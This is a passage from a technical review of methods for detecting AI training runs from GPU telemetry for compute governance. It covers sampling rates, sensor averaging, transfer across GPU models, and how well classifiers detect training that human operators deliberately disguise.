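| Autocorrelation | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 1.00 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Rahman and Tajdari use all of these delays except 7 seconds, so their autocorrelations miss the cycle. They also apply a Fourier transform to the power signal, which should reveal the cycle.

Periodic GPU activity doesn't prove that a job is training a model. Sheinberg and colleagues describe a neuroscience job whose GPUs exchanged data about once a minute within a larger 17-minute cycle, and a psychology job with bursts every 10 and 60 seconds. They don't say what either job computed. Physics simulations also repeat a calculation at each time step, so a classifier needs examples of periodic work that isn't training.

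It is also hard to remove levels completely. If one chip draws ten times as much power as another in the same pattern, its standard deviation is also ten times as large. Rahman and Tajdari don't list the standard deviation among the level features they withheld from their second forest, so some information about level may remain. They also credit cumulative energy with helping to catch disguised training. If they compute it over a fixed window of 30 seconds, it is the average power times 30, which makes it a level feature.

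### The roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from the GPU's memory. The roofline model uses it to calculate how fast a program can run at best:

highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Siavashi and colleagues list the H100 NVL's peak speed as 835 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth as 3.9 trillion bytes per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 214 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of workloads that do fewer operations per byte than this, and arithmetic speed limits those that do more.

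Processing m tokens at once through a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights takes 2 × m × 4,096² operations. If each value is stored in two bytes, the GPU moves 2 × (4,096² + 2 × m × 4,096) bytes to read the weights and input and write the output.

| Tokens at once | Operations per byte | Highest speed (trillion operations per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.9 | 0.5% |
| 32 | 32 | 123 | 15% |
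| 512 | 410 | 835 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,365 | 835 | 100% |

Generating text for one user corresponds to the top row, while prefill and training usually belong further down. Adding the backward pass triples both the operations and the bytes, so their ratio stays the same and doesn't separate training from prefill. Only the optimizer update lowers the ratio a little, because it moves a lot of data for little arithmetic.

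Rahman and Tajdari tested how much training and non-training workloads overlap in arithmetic intensity. They ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 NVL and compared them with a set of training runs.

| Work | Configurations | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 models, prefill | 115 | Almost the same intensity with 32-bit numbers |
| ResNet image classifiers | 95 | Enter the training range as batches grow |
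| GPT-2 models, decode | 30 | Limited by memory |
| Vision transformers, another kind of image classifier | 19 | In the training range even with one image at a time |
| Models with less precise numbers | 18 | Intensity shifts, though the task is the same |
| ResNet-50, forward passes only | 9 | Not stated separately |

Of the 286 configurations, 101 (35.3 percent) fell inside the training range. According to a figure caption, the image classifiers, prefill and the less precise models are "squarely" inside it, but those groups contain 228 configurations, so more than half of those 228 must be outside it.

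The result rules out simply flagging every job whose arithmetic intensity looks like training, which would have raised a false alarm on more than a third of these configurations. The rate in a real data center could be quite different, because Rahman and Tajdari deliberately looked for difficult cases. Their training runs also used 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which large training runs commonly use, the same calculation moves half as many bytes and so has twice the intensity, which might change the overlap.

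The paper concludes that a classifier has to look at changes over time. That is plausible, but the sweep doesn't establish it. NVML doesn't report arithmetic intensity, so the paper's classifier uses average power and utilization as rough substitutes. Memory use, a level feature that the roofline model leaves out, might separate some of the 101 cases. The paper also gives no result for the time-based classifier on those cases.

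### Grouping programs by power spikes

*Minos* uses a feature between level and shape, the distribution of power readings. It was designed for choosing clock limits, so its groups describe how programs use a GPU rather than what they are for. The method works as follows:

1. Read the power every one to two milliseconds and discard readings below half the chip's rated limit.
2. Divide each remaining reading by the limit.
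3. Sort the results into bins, by default 0.1 wide, from 0.5 to 2.0.
4. Compute the share of readings in each bin, and group programs whose shares are similar.

Suppose a chip rated at 750 watts has power readings of 200, 400, 700, 950, 960 and 1,000 watts. The method discards the 200-watt reading. Dividing the others by 750 gives 0.53, 0.93, 1.27, 1.28 and 1.33, so the bin from 1.2 to 1.3 holds 40 percent of the remaining readings and three other bins hold 20 percent each.

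Dividing by the limit makes different chips easier to compare. But the shares don't depend on the order of the readings, so they don't capture rhythm. Discarding low readings also removes idle time, so a program that pauses after every step can get the same shares as one that never pauses.

The researchers found three groups of workloads, with few spikes, many spikes and a mixture. The group with many spikes included image generation, Llama inference, LAMMPS, which simulates molecules, and LULESH, which simulates shock waves. ResNet-50 was also in this group when trained on the large ImageNet collection, but training it on the smaller images of CIFAR-10 moved it to the mixed group. A summary table in the paper lists ResNet-50 only as mixed. Changing the batch size could also move Llama inference to another group.

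*Minos* also groups programs by how much SM throughput and memory bandwidth they use, averaged over kernels weighted by running time. Two implementations of PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, fell into different groups when run on the same data, one limited by arithmetic and the other by memory.

Training, inference and physics programs can all share a power profile, and one algorithm can have two different profiles, which is discouraging for a verifier. The study does show that the distribution of power contains more information than its average. The researchers set aside one program at a time and predicted its high power readings under a clock limit from the most similar remaining program. The average error was 4 percent when they judged similarity by power spikes and 14 percent when they used an earlier method based on average power. The test covered only 11 programs and measured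 power prediction, so the gain may not carry over to detecting training.

### Feature importance on the MIT data

Tang and colleagues ranked the features of their XGBoost classifier by how often, on average, splitting on a feature improved accuracy. The top three were:

1. the covariance of GPU utilization and CPU utilization
2. the variance of GPU utilization
3. the variance of power

The challenge sets contain no CPU readings, so the top item is probably an error. The most likely intended sensor is memory utilization, which is next to GPU utilization in the files and is the only other sensor measured in percent.

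The paper ranks the features by importance but gives no values, so the third feature could be almost as important as the first or far less important. Because the covariance features mix level with variation, the ranking also doesn't show whether level or shape matters more.

Memory use could matter more than its absence from the top three suggests. Thirteen of the 28 features involve free memory, used memory or both. Free memory falls by about as much as used memory rises, so the thirteen features contain only about six different numbers, ignoring signs. XGBoost can spread its splits over these near-copies, which lowers the rank of each.

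The ranking is of limited use to a verifier, because the signals that distinguish a VGG from a U-Net may be useless for telling training from inference.

### Removing one signal at a time

An ablation study, in which researchers remove a signal, retrain the classifier and measure how much worse it performs, would show more directly which signals matter. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Rahman and Tajdari report one, although the MIT team suggested to contestants that some features might be unnecessary.

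Rahman and Tajdari don't publish importance values either. They say they kept XGBoost to provide them, but the figure they refer to shows detection rates for different disguises. They also don't compare their second forest with a version that keeps the level features, a comparison that would test their main design choice. They write that the classifier learned to recognize NVLink traffic, but none of their nine signals measures it. At most, the classifier could have detected side effects of that traffic, such as dips in power while GPUs wait for data.

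Some indirect evidence suggests that a classifier can work with few signals. Jakobsche and colleagues identified 11 CPU programs from a single memory reading, and Kimpson flagged undeclared training from a GPU's supply current alone. Neither result shows which NVML signals a classifier needs to recognize training among many kinds of work.

A useful ablation would remove related signals together. Dropping used memory from the MIT data would change almost nothing if free memory stayed in, and temperature could partly make up for missing power readings. Fitting a classifier to each signal alone would also help, starting with power, because a sensor outside the GPU can measure power without relying on the operator's software.

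## How often to sample and for how long

Classifying jobs from GPU telemetry requires choosing how often to read the sensors and how long a window of readings to classify at once. The MIT team took ten readings a second and used windows of about a minute, while Rahman and Tajdari took one reading a second and used 30-second windows. The sampling rate limits the fastest rhythm that can be detected, and the window length limits the slowest.

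### A training step of 0.3 seconds

A GPU might repeat a training step every 0.3 seconds, or about 3.3 times a second, drawing 300 watts for the first 0.2 seconds of each step and 150 watts for the rest. Regular readings can capture only rhythms slower than half the sampling rate, which is called the Nyquist limit. Ten readings a second are enough for this job because they capture rhythms below five cycles a second, but one reading a second is too slow because its limit is one cycle every two seconds.

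The step still appears in the slower recording, but as a false slow rhythm, an effect called aliasing. The table shows readings taken once a second from a sensor that measures power at an instant and from one that averages it over the previous second.

| Time (s) | Time since the step began (s) | Instant power (W) | Average over the previous second (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.15 | 300 | 255 |
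| 2.05 | 0.25 | 150 | 247.5 |
| 3.05 | 0.05 | 300 | 247.5 |
| 4.05 | 0.15 | 300 | 255 |
| 5.05 | 0.25 | 150 | 247.5 |
| 6.05 | 0.05 | 300 | 247.5 |

The instant readings repeat every three seconds. Taking ten readings a second would give the same numbers in the same order, but they would repeat every 0.3 seconds, the true length of the step.

The false rhythm's frequency is the difference between the step rate and the nearest whole number of steps per second, here 3.33 − 3 = 0.33 cycles a second. This frequency is a poor way to identify a job because small changes in step length can alter it greatly. Lengthening the step from 0.3 to 0.32 seconds would change the rhythm from three seconds to eight, and a step of exactly 0.25 seconds would produce a flat line. Real steps also vary a little in length, which blurs the pattern.

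The instant readings preserve other properties of the signal. They average 250 watts, which is the job's true average, and two-thirds of them are at 300 watts, which is the true share. The averaged readings have the same mean, but their standard deviation is 3.5 watts, compared with 71 watts for the instant readings, so the same job can look steady or variable depending on the sensor.

### Polling, updating and averaging

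Software can request a reading at any time, but it gets a new value only after the sensor updates. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, examined nvidia-smi's power readings on more than 70 GPUs. To find the update interval, they ran a rapidly changing load and timed how long each reported value stayed the same. They then ran a load that completed one cycle of high and low power per update. A sensor that averages over the whole interval should report a constant value halfway between high and low. An RTX 3090 did, but an A100's readings rose and fell, so its sensor must average over a shorter period. They estimated that period by simulating readings with different averaging times and choosing the time that best matched the real readings.

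The last column of the table follows from their results.

| GPU and power reading | New value every | Averaged over | Share of time covered at one reading a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms | 1% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 2.5% |
| H100, "instant" | 100 ms | 25 ms | 2.5% |
| H100, default | 100 ms | 1 s | 100% |
| RTX 3090, "instant" | 100 ms | 100 ms | 10% |
| GH200, GPU power | 100 ms | 20 ms | 2% |

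MIT sampled its V100s every 100 milliseconds, so its power column probably covers about a tenth of each job's running time. Rahman and Tajdari's power column may measure different things on different GPUs. If they used NVML's default reading, it would be a one-second average on an H100 and a brief sample on an A100. The newest chips in their data, such as the B200, came out after the study by Yang and colleagues, so those sensors may behave differently again.

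Gaps in the sensor's coverage can make power readings unreliable for short programs. Yang and colleagues ran the same kernel four times within 325 milliseconds on an A100, and the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. The gaps matter less for a long training job because its steps usually drift relative to the sensor's schedule, so the readings eventually cover every part of the step.

Polling faster doesn't help once the sensor limits the time resolution. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reads NVML power every 50 milliseconds, but treats the readings as only a smoothed curve because each one is a one-second average. For its main results, it uses NVML's cumulative energy counter, which gives the energy used between any two readings. *Kareus* (2026), a system for saving energy during training, gets a stable measurement by repeating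 each small piece of work for five seconds, which a verifier can't ask a suspect to do. *PowerSensor3* (2025) instead uses a sensor outside the GPU.

A verifier who wants power readings from an H100 therefore has to specify which type of reading to use as well as how often to poll it. At ten polls a second, the 0.3-second step would be visible in the "instant" reading but almost invisible in the default one. Yang and colleagues found that on the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU, the "instant" reading also includes the CPU's power.

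Like the power readings, the PCIe readings have gaps. Each one covers only the past 20 milliseconds, according to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi. At one reading a second, they miss 98 percent of each second, so a batch of data can easily reach the GPU between two readings.

AMD's chips have similar problems. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports that the averaged power reading of an MI300A takes a few seconds to show a jump from idle to full load. Reading 24 sensors on a node also made the sampling intervals irregular.

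### Errors in the power readings

Power readings are slightly off even under a constant load. Yang and colleagues compared them with an external meter and found errors of about 5 percent in most cases, which is 35 watts at a draw of 700 watts. NVIDIA's documentation gave the error as 5 watts. The error comes mainly from small differences between the resistors that measure current, so it varies from card to card, even within one model. On any one card, reported power rises almost exactly in proportion to real power. The error can therefore cause mistakes in a classifier that compares power levels across cards, but it barely affects the rhythm of a job's power draw.

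Timing causes larger errors than the resistors do. When Yang and colleagues ran each of nine programs once to measure its energy use, the average error was 39 percent. Repeating the runs and correcting for the sensor's delay reduced the error to 5 percent.

Rahman and Tajdari checked NVML on an RTX 5080 against a smart plug that measured the whole computer. For ordinary workloads, each additional watt reported by NVML corresponded to 0.97 additional watts at the wall. That figure should be somewhat above 1, because a power supply wastes some of the electricity it draws. The measurements also scatter around the fitted line by 38 watts. The test would reveal a gross error but not one of 5 percent, though Rahman and Tajdari take it as confirmation that NVML is accurate.

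### Why one reading a second can be enough

One reading a second is too slow to capture individual training steps, but it is enough to measure many useful features, including average power, the share of time spent idle and the amount of memory in use. It can also capture slower events, such as loading data, testing the model on held-out examples or waiting for users' requests. Even at this rate, a chatbot whose traffic comes and goes over tens of seconds will look different from a steady training job.

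Even slower polling is enough for averages over a long period. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates how efficiently GPUs work from their clock speed and the activity of their matrix-multiplication units. During one long matrix multiplication on an H100, the clock moved between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. Readings taken every 30 seconds for 50 minutes still gave an efficiency estimate of about 55 percent, with an uncertainty below 0.22 percentage points.

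The right sampling rate depends on the load as well as the question. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) sampled power every ten seconds for steady test programs that ran for at least ten minutes, but every 100 milliseconds for a vision transformer, because its load changed over time.

Polling can also be too infrequent for any purpose. *Analyzing Performance Properties Collected by the PerSyst Scalable HPC Monitoring Tool* (2020) found that readings every ten minutes left too few data points for many jobs, and called for at least one every 30 seconds. The median job on TX-GAIA lasts four minutes, so polling every ten minutes would miss a job of that length 60 percent of the time and otherwise record a single reading.

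### Which part of the job, and how much of it

Almost every MIT classifier did worst on the first minute of a job, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be due to data loading. The results of Weiss and colleagues fit this explanation, since window length mattered much only at the start of a job. The GPU driver can also distort early readings, as NVIDIA warns that utilization can read high while the driver starts up and clears errors from memory.

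An operator can wait a few minutes before classifying a job, but an inspector who arrives unannounced sees a random part of it. MIT's test on random minutes is therefore more relevant for inspections.

Rahman and Tajdari tested windows of 5 to 120 seconds for detecting training. Accuracy was 98.15 percent at 5 seconds, 98.81 percent at 10, and between 98.2 and 99.0 percent from 15 seconds on. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty of 0.84 percentage points they report for 30-second windows, so the test doesn't show which length is best.

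Accuracy hardly suffered with 5-second windows, even though five readings are too few to compute autocorrelations at delays of 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Slow rhythms must therefore be unnecessary for classifying most of these windows. However, some features describe how memory use changed over the first 30 seconds. If Rahman and Tajdari computed these from the start of the run, the 5-second windows came with information from outside the window.

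Window length also made little difference when Copos and Peisert identified programs from a rack's electric current, and overlapping the groups of windows brought no significant improvement.

No published study appears to have varied both the sampling rate and the window length on the same labeled jobs. Rahman and Tajdari leave other sampling rates to future work. In the closest test, Weiss and colleagues got similar accuracy with 100 averages per run and with 1,000. This shows that a classifier can do without fine detail, but since each average used all the readings in its part of the run, it doesn't show that a monitor can poll less often.

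Researchers could use the MIT recordings to test this directly. Keeping every tenth reading would simulate a monitor that polls an instant sensor once a second, and averaging each group of ten would simulate a sensor like the H100's default. They could try both methods with several window lengths.

### Rare events and short bursts

The accuracies at 5 to 30 seconds apply to jobs whose behavior is visible in any short stretch of telemetry, such as uninterrupted training or steady inference. Some signs of training occur too rarely to appear in every such stretch.

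Suppose, for example, that a job pauses for 10 seconds every 30 minutes to save a copy of the model. A random 30-second window has about a 2 percent chance of including part of a pause ((30 + 10) / 1,800). A monitor would have to run for about an hour to be sure of recording two pauses and measuring the time between them.

Gradient accumulation can require both a longer window and faster sampling. With this technique, a program adds up the gradients from several batches before it updates the weights, usually to save memory. If each batch takes 0.3 seconds and the program updates the weights after every 100 batches, it does so once every 30 seconds, and a monitor needs at least a minute or so to detect that rhythm. If each update lasts only 0.1 seconds, a monitor that takes an instant reading once a second will miss nine out of ten updates.

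Short bursts of training cause the opposite problem, because a long window dilutes them. Suppose a GPU normally draws 150 watts but draws 300 watts during a three-second burst of training. If the window contains the whole burst, the average power is only 165 watts over 30 seconds but 240 watts over 5 seconds.

A burst may also straddle two windows. *A Survey of Phase Classification Techniques for Characterizing Variable Application Behavior* (2019) describes how fixed-length windows can cut a program's phases in the middle. One remedy is to vary the window length with the program's behavior, and another is to overlap the windows. If windows last W seconds and a new one starts every S seconds, any burst of up to W − S seconds fits inside at least one of them. Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second windows start every 15 seconds, so any burst of up to 15 seconds fits inside at least one window.

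Shorter windows mean more decisions, however, and so more chances for false alarms. At the same error rate per window, a monitor that classified a new 5-second window every 5 seconds would raise three times as many false alarms as one that classified a window every 15 seconds.

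## New GPUs, new clusters, new software

A verifier would normally train a classifier on GPUs it can experiment with, then use it on an operator's GPUs. The operator's GPUs may be a newer model with more memory and a higher power limit, in a building with different cooling. Drivers, software libraries and the kinds of neural networks people train also change. Any of these differences can make the classifier fail.

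All the labeled jobs in the MIT papers ran on V100s with 32 GB of memory in one cluster. Tang et al. and Weiss et al. report tests of their classifiers only on recordings from that cluster, so the accuracies of 93 and 95 percent apply only there.

### Variation within one GPU model

Even GPUs of the same model give different readings for the same program. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, measured this on more than 90 percent of the GPUs in each of five large clusters. One of them, Longhorn, is air-cooled and has 416 V100s. Its GPUs all ran the same matrix multiplication, with a maximum clock speed of 1,530 MHz and a power limit of 300 watts. Their clock speeds ranged from 1,300 to 1,440 MHz, and some drew only about 250 watts. Temperatures differed by 33 °C across the middle half of the GPUs.

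Cooling with water or mineral oil made temperatures more uniform but didn't reduce the differences in power and speed, which were consistent across times of day and days of the week. Administrators' settings add to the differences. The V100s at MIT had a power limit of 250 watts, 50 watts below Longhorn's.

Speed varied most in programs that do a lot of arithmetic. On Longhorn, the time per training step of ResNet-50 varied by 22 percent between GPUs, excluding outliers, while PageRank varied by only 1 percent. These differences affect a classifier that relies on rhythm. With one instant power reading per second, a training step that takes 0.3 seconds produces a false rhythm that repeats every three seconds. On a GPU that needs 10 percent longer, the step takes 0.33 seconds and the false rhythm repeats every 33 seconds, longer than a 30-second window.

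A driver update can change the readings even if the GPU and the program stay the same. Yang and colleagues found that driver 530, which *PowerSensor3* dates to May 2023, changed the averaging period of the default power reading to 100 milliseconds on some newer cards. Later drivers went back to one second and offered the shorter average as a separate "instant" reading. For the 0.3-second step, sampled at the same moments as in the earlier example, the standard deviation is 35 watts with the 100-millisecond average and 3.5 watts with the one-second average. A classifier that uses the standard deviation could therefore change its answer after a driver update.

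### A V100 threshold on an H200

An H200 has 141 GB of memory, more than four times as much as MIT's V100s. *Minos* reports that power limits have also risen, from 300 watts to between 500 and 750 watts and then to over 1,400 watts, within four generations of AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. The made-up jobs below assume a limit of 250 watts for the V100 and 700 watts for the H200.

| Job | Power (W) | Share of power limit | Memory used (GB) | Share of memory |
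|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a V100 | 225 | 90% | 24 | 75% |
| Chatbot on a V100 | 125 | 50% | 16 | 50% |
| Chatbot on an H200 | 350 | 50% | 70 | 50% |
| The V100 training job, moved to an H200 | 420 | 60% | 24 | 17% |

Suppose a classifier has seen only the two V100 jobs and sets its thresholds halfway between them, at 175 watts and 20 GB. The chatbot on the H200 draws twice the threshold power and uses 3.5 times the threshold memory, so the classifier labels it as training. According to *Minos*, an AMD MI300X draws about 170 watts when nearly idle, just below the power threshold.

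A random forest has the same problem, because each of its trees compares readings with fixed thresholds. No V100 job can use more than 32 GB, so a forest trained on V100s has no thresholds above that and treats 33 GB and 141 GB the same.

### What normalization repairs

Normalization rescales readings to make them comparable. One method divides power by the GPU's power limit and memory use by its memory capacity. This changes the thresholds in the table to 70 percent of the power limit and about 63 percent of memory capacity, and the classifier no longer flags the chatbot on the H200.

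But it now misses the last job. The training program still needs 24 GB after the move, a small part of the H200's memory, and the network is too small to keep the larger chip fully busy. Dividing by capacity works for software that reserves a fixed share of the GPU's memory, as some chatbot servers do, but not when the network and batch size determine how much memory a job needs.

Users may also run larger batches or problems on a larger GPU, which can change a program's power profile. In *Minos*, a physics code called MILC moved from the group with few power spikes to the mixed group when it ran a larger problem.

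Tang and colleagues standardized their readings using averages and standard deviations from V100 data. Applying the same numbers to H200 readings wouldn't help, because it only changes the units, so a threshold at 175 watts would still be at 175 watts.

A verifier could instead recompute the averages and standard deviations from unlabeled readings on the new cluster. This is a simple form of domain adaptation, the adjustment of a classifier to data from a new source, often without new labels. It works only if both clusters run a similar mix of jobs. Suppose two clusters have identical GPUs, on which training always draws 250 watts and inference 150 watts.

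| | Cluster with 80% training | Cluster with 20% training |
|---|---|---|
| Average power (W) | 230 | 170 |
| Standard deviation (W) | 40 | 40 |
| Training, standardized | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Inference, standardized | −2.0 | −0.5 |

A classifier trained on the first cluster might place its threshold halfway between training and inference, at −0.75. On the second cluster, both kinds of job have values above −0.75, so the classifier would flag all inference as training. The original threshold of 200 watts would have separated training from inference without error on both clusters. More complex domain adaptation methods might handle a different job mix, but published tests of them on job telemetry are hard to find.

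Another option is to use only features that don't depend on absolute levels. Rahman and Tajdari do this in their second forest, which separates training from inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, which measures a GPU's supply current with an external probe, uses only such features, 30 in total. These features remove the direct effect of a higher power limit, but a new GPU can also change the shape of the signal.

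Suppose a V100 computes for 0.2 seconds in each training step and then waits 0.1 seconds for the next batch of data. A GPU four times as fast would compute for 0.05 seconds and, if the data arrived no faster, still wait 0.1 seconds. The same program would then have steps half as long and keep the GPU busy for a third of the time instead of two-thirds.

### The 2026 transfer tests

Rahman and Tajdari first tested how well a classifier transfers between GPU models by training it on one model and testing it on another. Accuracy was above 90 percent whenever both were data-center GPUs. Classifiers trained on consumer cards (the RTX 4050, 5080 and 5090) often scored below 50 percent on data-center GPUs, which is worse than random guessing. A classifier could get such a score by giving nearly every window the same answer.

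The difference in memory size can't fully explain these failures. An H200 has 4.4 times as much memory as an RTX 5090, but transfer between the B200 and the smaller A100 stayed above 90 percent even though the B200 has 4.8 times as much memory. The kind of work may also have mattered. Consumer cards have too little memory for the largest language models in the study, so classifiers trained on telemetry from those cards probably had few examples of jobs like the ones that filled the data-center GPUs.

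It is therefore hard to predict how well a classifier trained on MIT's V100s would work on an H200. The V100 and H200 are both data-center GPUs, but the V100 has only as much memory as an RTX 5090, and the labeled jobs at MIT trained much smaller networks than people run on an H200.

In the second test, Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth. They compared this with training and testing on a single GPU model.

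| GPU | Memory (GB) | Trained on the same GPU model (%) | Trained on the other eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4050 Laptop | 6 | 95.14 | 100 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 | 99.93 | 100 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 97.57 | 100 |
| A100, 40 GB | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| A100, 80 GB | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| H100, 80 GB | 80 | 99.43 | 100 |
| H100 NVL | 94 | 99.52 | 100 |
| H200 | 141 | 99.73 | 100 |
| B200 | 192 | 99.55 | 99.80 |

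The text of the paper gives 99.4 percent for the B200 instead of 99.80 percent. Both figures are excellent, but they apply only to undisguised jobs.

A classifier trained without any data from the laptop card did better on that card than one trained only on its data. Evidently, a wide range of training examples mattered more than examples from the same chip.

Most of the held-out GPUs also had similar models among the other eight. The two A100s differ mainly in memory, and both H100s and the H200 belong to the same generation, Hopper. Only the RTX 4050 had no other GPU from its generation in the set. The B200 shares its generation only with two consumer cards, and it is the only GPU with a score below 100 percent. A stricter test would hold out all three Hopper models at once.

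The tests also don't show whether removing absolute levels helps with transfer, because the transfer chart is for a single forest, not the two-stage classifier.

### New hardware, familiar work

These near-perfect scores are less impressive because the classifier had probably already seen many of the same programs on other GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari don't list which workloads ran on which GPU, but they mention that not every workload ran on every configuration, for instance because of memory limits. This implies that they ran the same programs on different GPUs where they could. When they held out the B200, the training data therefore probably included many of its programs running on an H200 or an H100.

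Jobs from new workloads appear to be harder to identify than jobs on new GPUs. Accuracy on held-out workloads averaged 97.6 percent, even though the GPUs were not new. That is an error rate of 2.4 percent, at least ten times the B200's 0.2 percent in the table.

A verifier would often face an unfamiliar GPU and an unfamiliar workload at once, because companies buy new GPUs partly to run larger or newer networks. Rahman and Tajdari could test this with their existing recordings by removing both the B200 and one workload from the training data, then testing the classifier on that workload running on the B200. They don't report such a test.

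*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* tests the opposite case, new networks on familiar hardware. It uses recordings of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, all running on a single H200. On models that were not in its training data, the classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. The paper does not establish whether this result holds on other devices, and Kimpson got mixed results when applying the paper's published classifiers to new H200 recordings.

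Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a regulator could train one classifier and use it at any site, even on GPU models missing from its training data. Their tests support this only in part, because every job ran within one server, on at most eight NVIDIA GPUs. A large training run spans many servers, and its GPUs spend time waiting for data to arrive over the network. Rahman and Tajdari expect this communication to make training easier to recognize, but they have not yet tested this.

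### Other clusters, later dates and other manufacturers

There is little evidence from tests that move a classifier from one working cluster to another. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), a system for detecting faults in supercomputers, met a practical obstacle when it was tried on a public dataset from another system, Eclipse. The dataset had no temperature, fan or power readings, so only the first of INSIGHT-HPC's three stages could run. That stage performed about as well as Prodigy, an existing detector tested on the same data, but only after being retrained on healthy examples from Eclipse. The test therefore showed that the code could be reused on another system, but didn't measure whether the trained model could be. It also involved finding faults rather than identifying jobs.

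Detection is even harder to test at the scale of a whole data center. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) generates its power traces from a mathematical model of training, fine-tuning and inference. These simulated traces can help determine how precise a power meter would have to be, but they can't show how well a detector would work given the real differences between data centers.

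Readings can also change over time on the same GPU. Kimpson recorded the supply current of one H200 on several days while it generated text with the same language model. A detector fitted to about four minutes of one day's recording flagged 11 percent of the windows in the rest of that recording as unfamiliar, and 29 percent of the windows from other days.

Kimpson's main detector, fitted to recordings from several days, flagged only 0.6 percent of text-generation windows in two runs it hadn't seen. It also had more data and used a different rule to set the threshold, so the improvement may not come entirely from covering more days. All the text-generation runs took place within five days, which is too short to show the effects of aging hardware, changing seasons or a year of software updates.

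Moving to another manufacturer's chips could change what the readings mean. *Minos* used both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs but didn't compare their utilization directly, because the companies' tools measure it differently. It also calculated AMD power from the chip's energy counter, because AMD's power reading was so heavily averaged. A classifier trained on NVML readings would need substitute inputs before anyone could test it on an AMD GPU. Rahman and Tajdari leave AMD and Huawei GPUs, and Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, to future work.

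## Operators who disguise their work

Classifiers can fail by accident on new chips and unfamiliar programs, but someone who wants to hide training can also cause a failure deliberately, by changing the program until its telemetry looks like that of other work. Rahman and Tajdari spent most of their study on this problem. They assumed that a person hiding training can change what the GPU does but can't falsify its readings.

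### Customers and operators

The study considers two kinds of evader.

| | Cloud customer | Hardware operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hides training from | The cloud provider | An outside regulator |
| Controls | Its own programs | All software on the machines, and which jobs run where |
| Doesn't control | The host's operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, the hardware | The GPU's readings and their path to the regulator, provided that special hardware protects them |

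For most customers, it is reasonable to assume the readings are true, because the provider reads NVML with its own software. The exception is a customer who rents a whole server and installs the operating system. An operator always controls the software that reads NVML, so a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware to rule out forged readings.

Instead of disguising the program, customers can split a training run among several providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Catching this still depends on each provider recognizing its own part as training.

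The disguises in the study change only the program, so either evader could use them. An operator has more options because it also controls the machine's configuration and what else runs on each GPU.

### Five rounds of disguise and refitting

In each round of their work, Rahman and Tajdari wrote disguises aimed at the weaknesses of their current classifier, then retrained it on recordings of those disguises and sometimes gave it new features. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. Some change how busy the GPU looks, and others reduce memory use, imitate another program or make training resemble inference.

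The table shows the percentage of disguised training that each of three versions of the classifier detected. Ranges run from the worst-detected disguise to the best-detected one.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Families | Fitted on ordinary work only | Fitted on earlier rounds | Fitted on other disguises, including some from this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes how busy the GPU looks | 3 | 6–96 | – | 59–100 |
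| 2 | Reduces memory use or imitates other programs | 6 | 0–91 | 20–95 | 80–100 |
| 3 | Makes training resemble inference | 2 | 52–60 | 48–57 | 87–100 |
| 4 | Combines methods, on one GPU | 3 | 19–100 | 83–100 | 98–100 |
| 4 | Spreads the work over several GPUs | 4 | 72–100 | 71–100 | 99.6–100 |
| 5 | Exploits knowledge of the classifier | 2 | Not measured | 6–100 | 43–87 |

In every round, once the classifier had been fitted to a disguise, it detected all new runs that used that disguise. This is encouraging, but the verifier needs recordings of the disguise, so it must first catch someone using it or think of it itself. Kimpson points out that a verifier can fit such a classifier only to the disguises it anticipated.

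The last column better indicates how well the classifier detects unfamiliar disguises. For each family of disguises, the researchers trained the classifier on ordinary work and disguises from other families, then tested it on the family left out. Detection averaged 95.2 percent over the 18 families from the first four rounds and 92.2 percent over all 20. Training on other disguises clearly helped. The ordinary classifier missed one disguise from round 2 every time, but the retrained one detected it 80.4 percent of the time, even though its training data didn't include that disguise.

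Six of the 18 families in the average barely worked as disguises, since the ordinary classifier already detected them more than 90 percent of the time. The average for the other twelve is 92.8 percent.

An operator can choose the disguise that works best, so average detection rates matter little. Five of the 20 families of disguises had detection rates below 90 percent: 42.6, 59.1, 80.4, 87.3 and 87.4. The disguise detected 59.1 percent of the time came from round 1, so an operator wouldn't need inside knowledge of the classifier to escape detection fairly often. That rate may be too low, though, because the classifier may have had few disguises to learn from. The paper's method section describes fitting on every other disguise, but its appendix mentions only disguises from the same and earlier rounds. If the appendix is right, the classifier had only two other families to learn from in round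 1.

The column for earlier rounds shows how a finished classifier performed on new disguises. In round 3 it detected only about half of the disguised training. A regulator could face the same problem after deploying a classifier, because operators can create new disguises before the regulator has any examples of them. The last column is more favorable to the regulator because the classifier had already learned from disguises that the same people wrote in the same round. However, Rahman and Tajdari knew exactly where their classifier was weak. An operator without access to it would have to guess, and might be less successful at disguising training.

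### When the evader knows the classifier

In round 5, the evader could examine the classifier from round 4, and its best disguise escaped detection 94 percent of the time. After refitting, the classifier detected 87.4 percent of one family and 42.6 percent of the other when each was left out. The "43–87%" in the paper's abstract is therefore two averages, one for each family.

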